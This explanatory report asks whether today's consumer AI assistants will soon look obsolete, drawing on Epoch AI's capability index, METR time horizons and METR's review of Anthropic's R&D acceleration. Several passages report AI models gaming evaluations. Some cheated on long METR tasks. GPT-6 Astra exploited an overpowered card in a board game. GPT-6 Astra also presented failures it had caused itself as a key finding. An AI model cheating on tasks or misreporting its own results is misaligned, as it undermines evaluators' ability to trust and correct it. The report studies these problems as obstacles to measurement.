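# Will today's consumer AI assistants look obsolete within a few years?

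## What it would mean for an assistant to become obsolete

A consumer assistant is an AI product that ordinary people use for everyday requests, such as drafting a letter or setting a timer. ChatGPT, Gemini, Siri and Alexa are among the best known. Some assistants are apps or websites, while others, called embedded assistants, are built into a phone, speaker, car or operating system. The programs behind them have improved quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people who follow the field often say that today's assistants will look primitive within a few years. If "a few years" means two to four, counted from December 2026, the claim can be checked between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030.

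### The claim as its supporters put it

The best-known version of the claim comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in a 2024 talk at Stanford University. Asked whether OpenAI's spending worried him, Altman replied that ChatGPT was "mildly embarrassing at best" and that GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time, was "by a lot" the dumbest model that his listeners would ever have to use again (Stanford eCorner, *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?*, 2024, transcript). He was defending OpenAI's habit of releasing products early and often. He argued that he would rather release something embarrassing than build a far stronger system in private and surprise everyone with it, because people and institutions need time to adjust.

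Altman was more specific in the same talk, saying that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4, that GPT-6 could be a lot smarter again, and that "we are not near the top of this curve", as quoted in Maginative's *A Conversation with Sam Altman on the Possibilities of AI*. In an interview that Quartz covered that March, he had already said that the tools of the day would "kind of suck" when people looked back from a few years ahead. Altman had the next models to sell, so it makes sense to check the remark against later scores, and there are now enough of them to do so.

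Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the Wharton School, offers the same idea as advice. The last of the four rules in his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) is "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use." Asked about the rule on a Stanford Seed podcast (2024), he said that it was still early and much was still being built. He also complained that startups were designing products around the weaknesses of current models, as if those weaknesses would last. According to NAB Amplify, he called a standstill the least likely of four scenarios, because even if all work on the core models stopped, there would still be another ten years of development to come.

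Mollick's rule gives the direction of change but not its speed. Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence* reports that he thinks the two most likely futures are linear growth and exponential growth, which could look very different after four years. Someone could accept the rule completely and still expect to be talking to the same kitchen speaker in 2030. Altman's remark leaves a similar gap, because he was talking about a model and most people would say they use ChatGPT.

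### The product and the model inside it

A language model is the trained program that produces an assistant's answers. The assistant is everything the user deals with, including the name, the app or voice, the saved conversations and the price. An assistant may run on many models over its life, and may share a model with other assistants. Mollick's *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era* (2026) distinguishes the model from the app and from the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and work through tasks with many steps. In his example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 answers questions in a chat window but can work for hours on its own inside Claude Code, a programming tool.

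The distinction between model and product matters because either can become obsolete while the other stays current. A provider can change the model overnight without the user installing anything. ChatGPT kept its name while OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 and its successors. Siri and Alexa, by contrast, spent years sorting spoken requests into commands that their makers had prepared, while language models elsewhere improved rapidly.

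Which model a person gets also matters. A frontier model is one of the most capable models publicly available at a given date; GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but is far from it now. A default model is the one an assistant uses when the user has chosen nothing, and it can be much less capable than a frontier model. In a December 2023 remark quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Mollick said that when he asked audiences who used the free version of ChatGPT, almost every hand went up, but when he asked who used GPT-4, almost none did. He thought this explained why advanced AI seemed a huge deal to a few people and left the rest indifferent. By August 2025 the choice of model had become harder to see. In another post that Willison quoted, Mollick complained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question without paying to pick a model sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst,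 possibly within one conversation.

A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The label has since become less useful for telling models apart, because nearly every leading model now works this way to some degree.

### Four tests of obsolescence

"Obsolete" can mean several things, and an argument about whether assistants will be obsolete by 2030 goes nowhere until the two sides pick one. Four tests cover the cases in this report:

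- Outperformed: a newer model does better at the same price.
- Withdrawn: the provider removes the assistant, or the model inside it.
- Abandoned: users leave it.
- Incompatible: the device cannot run the replacement.

An assistant fails a test if the test's description fits it. The comparison is "at the same price" because a better model that costs ten times as much does not make a cheap one obsolete. For someone on a free plan, the relevant comparison is with another free model.

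The tests also differ in who settles them. Researchers can compare a model with others to establish that it is outperformed. Companies decide when to withdraw a model, and the withdrawal date makes it possible to state its service life, the time from its arrival in a product to its removal. Abandonment is up to users and shows only in usage figures, which companies publish when it suits them. Incompatibility depends on the memory and processor in a device bought years ago. It matters most for on-device models, which run on the user's phone or computer instead of in a data center.

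Marlow is an invented assistant that comes free with one brand of phone. People use it for recipes, reminders and bus times. Two years after its launch, a rival's free assistant outperforms it with a much better model. But Marlow's maker keeps it running, its users see no reason to switch, and their phones could run a replacement. Marlow has failed one test and passed three. Altman and Mollick would both have been right about it, though its users would not have noticed. If the maker then puts a new model into Marlow, the old model is withdrawn, but the assistant continues and improves.

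### Putting a number on "better"

Only the first of these tests needs a measure of ability. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way, on which a model scores between 0% and 100%. Once the leading models score close to 100%, their scores no longer separate a good model from a better one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks reach that point within years or even months. Very hard benchmarks can't separate weak models, because they all score zero. So no single benchmark covers the range of ability from the models of 2023 to those of 2026.

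Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI and the others at Google DeepMind, got around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It is also a little like chess, where puzzles as well as players can have ratings. Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, and the three are tied together by a formula:

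expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 100% as capability increases and falling towards zero as it decreases. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and curve slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models scored on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were scored on both benchmarks.

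The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the public version of this scale. It dates from October 2025 and uses more than three dozen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI (2026). It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores that are neither close to zero nor close to perfect. The formula depends only on the gap between *C* and *D*, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Epoch sets both by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

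A benchmark's slope determines how much a given gain in capability raises the score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
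| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

### What ten points mean

Ten points is half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The scale is linear and has no maximum, so Epoch AI treats a rise from 100 to 110 as equal to one from 140 to 150. Under the index's formula, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. When the index came out, five points matched roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could finish, so ten would match a fourfold increase. The highest score has lately been rising by about 14 points a year.

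Whether a user would notice ten points depends on what the user asks. Scores listed by Epoch AI for three mathematics benchmarks illustrate this. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4 already scored 92% in March 2023, which left later models almost no room to improve. On a mock competition for strong high-school students, GPT-4 scored 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7% and GPT-5 87%. On FrontierMath, which is much harder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1% and GPT-5 25%. Someone who used an assistant only for school word problems would have seen little change between 2023 and 2025, while a student training for competitions would have seen it go from useless to very good.

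The index can also be used to check Altman's claim. In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162. Every OpenAI model in that list released since the Stanford talk scores above the original GPT-4, but the "by a lot" part of his claim took longer to come true. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model released within months of the talk, scored 126.9, less than a point above the original GPT-4 and slightly below the updated GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. Those gaps are far smaller than the margin of error.

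The same list shows that a model's name can be a poor guide to its ability. OpenAI released three models called GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, plain GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7. The 18-point gap between Instant and Pro is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so a claim about what GPT-5.5 can do may be true of one version and false of another.

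### What the score leaves out

Ho and colleagues say that the ECI does not account for speed or price, so one model's higher score is not enough to show that it outperforms another in the sense used here, which also requires comparing their prices. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and testers often run models with different instructions and more computation than a consumer product would use. Developers can also train models with particular benchmarks in mind, which inflates their scores.

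A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so one scale of difficulty does not fit both. The objection is fair, but it matters less for comparisons among models, since one number per model predicts the actual scores well on the benchmarks with the most data.

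The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't directly measure whether people like a model's tone or enjoy talking to it, which is probably its biggest omission for consumer assistants. Epoch needs scores that run from 0 to 1, so it left out rankings in which people vote for the answer they prefer out of two. A rising ECI is therefore good evidence that newer models outperform older ones, but rather poor evidence that people will stop using the older ones.

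### Where the improvement comes from

Developers have raised these scores mainly by using more computing power in training, by finding better training methods and, since late 2024, by letting models compute for longer on each answer. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold each year, though the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. If the central figure is right, better methods alone would account for roughly half of the yearly rise at the frontier. Reasoning models compute for longer on each answer and make heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. That technique suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that progress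 may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and much of what people ask an assistant for is of that kind.

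## METR's time horizon: how long a task the best models can finish

The Epoch Capabilities Index ranks models well, but its points mean little to people who haven't studied the scale. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reports its results in minutes and hours instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can finish at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to finish about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

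The time horizon uses the time a task takes people as a measure of its difficulty, not of how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents, meaning models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. Many small jobs also don't count as one long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

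### From timed experts to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method with a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take more than a day of work.

| Time a human expert needs | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script (a file of commands) out of four file names |
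| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a tool for testing financial trades, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, asked them to work quickly, and timed them. The first version of the project used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that gives one very slow attempt less weight. For some tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on expert estimates.

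A model then attempts every task, six times each in the current procedure. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. Staff also look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, whereas the ECI works out a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores.

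When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For the chance to be 80%, the expression inside σ has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is *h* × e^(−1.39/β). If *β* is 0.77, the 80% horizon is about one sixth of the 50% horizon.

A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

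### From two seconds to twelve hours

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). They were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happened to be too easy or too hard would shift all the models' horizons together.

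*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision of the measurement, uses 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14. The horizon's doubling time since 2019 is about 196 days with either set of tasks, though METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones. Some of that difference comes from the change of tasks, which lowered GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. METR considers the new suite better but accepts that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. The recent doubling time probably can't be stated more precisely than between four and five and a half months.

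Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at first seemed to have a horizon of about 14.5 hours. In March, METR found a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve-fitting that limits extreme estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, gives the corrected horizon as 12.0 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The doubling time since 2023 is now 129 days. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed in April with a horizon of 17.4 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. METR reported this only as "at least 16 hours".

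Multiplying a model's time horizon by the same amount may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found almost no rise in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

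The original GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so much of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was within this easy stretch, which probably makes the trend since 2023 look steeper than it should. But growth did not slow on the harder stretch that followed. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 100 days.

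### A projection from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6

A worked example gives a feel for how well the trend predicts. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The horizon people usually quote for it, 2 hours 17 minutes, fits METR's older suite, where GPT-5 scored 138 minutes. On the current suite its figure is 214 minutes. February 2026 is about 180 days later, so at one doubling every 131 days:

214 minutes × 2^(180/131) ≈ 555 minutes, or about 9.2 hours

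Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12.0 hours, about 30% more than projected and well within its margin of error. A projection starting from 138 minutes would have given 6 hours. Opus 4.6 would then have appeared to reach twice the projection, but most of the difference would have come from mixing two sets of tasks.

The match is less impressive than it looks. The 214-minute figure predates the March correction, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's estimate by about 8%. A similar cut for GPT-5 would lower the projection to 8.5 hours. METR also didn't calculate the 131-day doubling time until January, using data that included models released after August 2025. The 207-day doubling time known in August gives a projection of 6.5 hours.

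Opus 4.6 also held the record. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, had a horizon of 6.4 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, had one of 5.7 hours. The trend follows the best model at any given time, so people using another company's top model may be some way behind it.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert, so one or two lucky runs can move the estimate by many hours. The human times for long tasks are also weakly supported. When METR released the suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated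 the rest. METR had already written in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed to build much longer tasks.

Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. According to Metavert's summary of a May 2026 risk report, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. The following month, METR could not produce a usable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

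By October 2026 METR had added no model to its results page since Mythos Preview. The May report estimated that the companies' unreleased models were probably at 16 hours or more. METR has also worked with Epoch AI on a harder test, MirrorCode, in which models can spend weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch. The best score as of July was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). METR's data show no sign that the growth has stopped, but they include no reliable measurement of any model that led the field in late 2026.

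### What a person who delegates needs to know

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% one. Metavert lists these corrected figures, and the ratio is calculated from them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
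| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

The 80% figure matters more to someone who delegates a task, because the point of delegating is to do something else in the meantime. A person who gives Claude Opus 4.6 ten twelve-hour tasks should expect about five failures, and has to check all ten to find out which. With ten 70-minute tasks, about two will fail, which is still a poor rate for something like booking trains. Metavert adds that if each step of a job succeeds 95% of the time, a twenty-step job succeeds only 36% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

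The ranking of the models can also change with the success rate used. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The margins of error overlap heavily, so Gemini may not be more dependable, but the 50% horizons don't establish that Opus 4.6 was twice as useful for unsupervised work.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the time a task takes a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task's length increased by a fixed amount, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gaps are wider, with 50% horizons four to ten times as long as the 80% ones. That would make sense if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, as GPT-5's results suggest. A model can fail even a short task because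 it lacks a particular skill.

The two horizons have grown at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. A sixfold gap between them is about 2.6 doublings, or eleven months at the recent pace. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 49 minutes in November 2025, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 60 minutes nine months earlier. On software tasks, dependable performance has arrived roughly a year after the first impressive results, well within "a few years".

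### Beyond tidy software tasks

It is much less certain whether any of this carries over to consumer assistants. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. METR has since found that performance falls substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

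How long a task takes also depends heavily on context. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the code's maintainers, and AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, a task that takes an outsider 12 hours might take someone who already knew the material between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. People have this kind of background knowledge about their own lives. Someone planning a family dinner knows which cousin is vegetarian and which two uncles can't sit together, while an assistant knows only what it has been told.

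METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, so the growth rate is more transferable than the horizons themselves. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, which means a figure of 12 hours for software is almost no guide to how long a model could manage someone's holiday bookings.

Many everyday requests, such as rewording an email or converting a recipe, take a person a few minutes, which was already below the 80% software horizon of the best models in 2025. Lengthening the horizon from one hour to twelve brings little direct benefit for these requests. It helps more with jobs that people don't yet give to an assistant, such as comparing a year of energy bills with every available tariff, provided that the result needs little checking.

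### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI has tested models on work its employees do. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They count 65% as a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or returned every one of these results from an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many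 examples of Epoch's house style. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment.

A second round in November included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, though these two top the ECI.

This is a small test, and most people don't ask an assistant to do research work like Epoch's, but it supports METR's finding about messy tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped one simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Assistants may well become dependable for consumers in the same way, one chore at a time, while the remaining chores still need supervision.

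### Learning from practice

A human helper who started out mediocre would improve after a few weeks on the job. To test whether models also improve with practice, Epoch AI built EBR-bench around *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game. A model plays the same opening part of the game 10 or 30 times and can keep notes. The model is told that only the last fifth of its games count, so it can experiment in the earlier ones without lowering its score.

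Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games and stayed far below an experienced player's score of 20 out of 21. They tried few of the possible card decks and kept making the same tactical mistakes. A strategy guide written by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 points in the original test, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

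The result did not last long. In October GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts, but it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Since then Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have become the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Ou's report is titled *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. At least on this game, models went from "no improvement" to "almost as much as humans" in less than six months.

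That is more direct evidence that today's assistants will soon look old than another doubling of the time horizon would be. An assistant that learned how a household runs after a few weeks of mistakes would make one that never learned seem primitive. But a household doesn't have the rules and score of a board game, and users may not be patient enough to let an assistant fail repeatedly while it learns.

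### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

The closest evidence on short everyday requests comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for which Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. A model answers every question six times, without tools such as a calculator or web search.

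Models are usually scored on the share of single answers they get right. Kelly and colleagues add a stricter measure, the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get sixteen in a row right about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

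Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the results understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy requests. Individual people answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, typically in about a minute, so the best models did better than a typical person on a single try. They did not give people the sixteen-answer test.

Visual mistakes, most often misjudged positions or miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning barely helped with them. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Everyday tasks such as reading a photographed bus timetable depend on vision, the skill that extra computation improves least.

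Newer models are improving on the strict score too. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and Fable 5.2 scored 74%. GPT-6 Astra scored 83% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92%. Small, fast models are much further behind on the strict score than on a single try. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was right 75% of the time on one try, 23 points below GPT-6.2 Astra, but its strict score was 26%, 67 points below.

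## Anthropic in 2026: evidence that model development is speeding up

How soon today's assistants look old depends partly on how fast companies build better models, and that pace seems to have picked up twice in recent years. The first speedup came around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024 and shows clearly in public scores. The second began at Anthropic in about October 2025. The public evidence for it is weaker, mostly because the best evidence isn't available to outsiders.

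### The public record

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the leading non-reasoning models on its index and another to the leading reasoning models. The top non-reasoning score rose by about 6 points a year across ten record-setting models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The top reasoning score rose by about 14 points a year across thirteen models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All thirteen are within about two points of their line, so progress since September 2024 has been fast but fairly steady. No model released between Fable 5 and mid-August 2026 beat its score, and by then the line was two points above it, a gap well within Epoch's margin of error.

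An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the top score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by 15 points a year afterwards. These figures differ from the newer ones mainly because Epoch used different data and fitted the trends differently. The earlier analysis started in December 2021, so its slow period included the large jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and its two trend lines had to meet at the break. The newer one starts with GPT-4 and lets the two groups of models overlap in time. In both analyses, the pace roughly doubles. The earlier analysis also leaves some doubt about whether reasoning models caused the speedup, because its 90% interval for the date of the break ends in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first of them.

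In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four metrics by fitting eight kinds of curve to each and checking how well they predicted later results. Progress accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, where reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as before. The fourth metric, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on working under those limits. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

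### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The evidence for a second acceleration comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

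*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither asked for nor got access to the models themselves. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
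|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If the main estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and METR said that most of these fit the data about equally well. The bottom of that range shows hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence besides the benchmarks, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgment.

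METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 may understate it.

Epoch AI's public scores give a rough measure of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. But it did not rise again over the rest of the summer, and measuring to mid-August instead of June lowers the ratio to 1.4.

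Anthropic's best score had been rising slowly before then, at less than 9 points a year between February and September 2025, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. At the end of September the company was three points behind GPT-5, and by the following June it was slightly ahead of OpenAI's best model. About a quarter of its gain between those dates came from catching up and overtaking, which probably explains some of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. For people who use ChatGPT or Gemini, 1.4 is the more relevant number.

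### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration and calls the figure substantially uncertain. The estimate applies only to the pace in October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the scores started to climb faster. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.

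The interviews are mixed. One researcher told METR that coding a single idea once took up to two days, so colleagues left some experiments untried, and that with AI help they now test far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR understands AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

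Staff's estimates of their own speed-up are much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such things accurately. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Redwood Research called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

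Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the increase in researchers' output from the amount of code they merged instead of from self-reports. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that this would more than double a researcher's total output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That assumption is questionable because the new code is largely written by AI, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

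### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

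METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but it said the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Some other details make that reliance harder to justify. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had received a job offer from Anthropic. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

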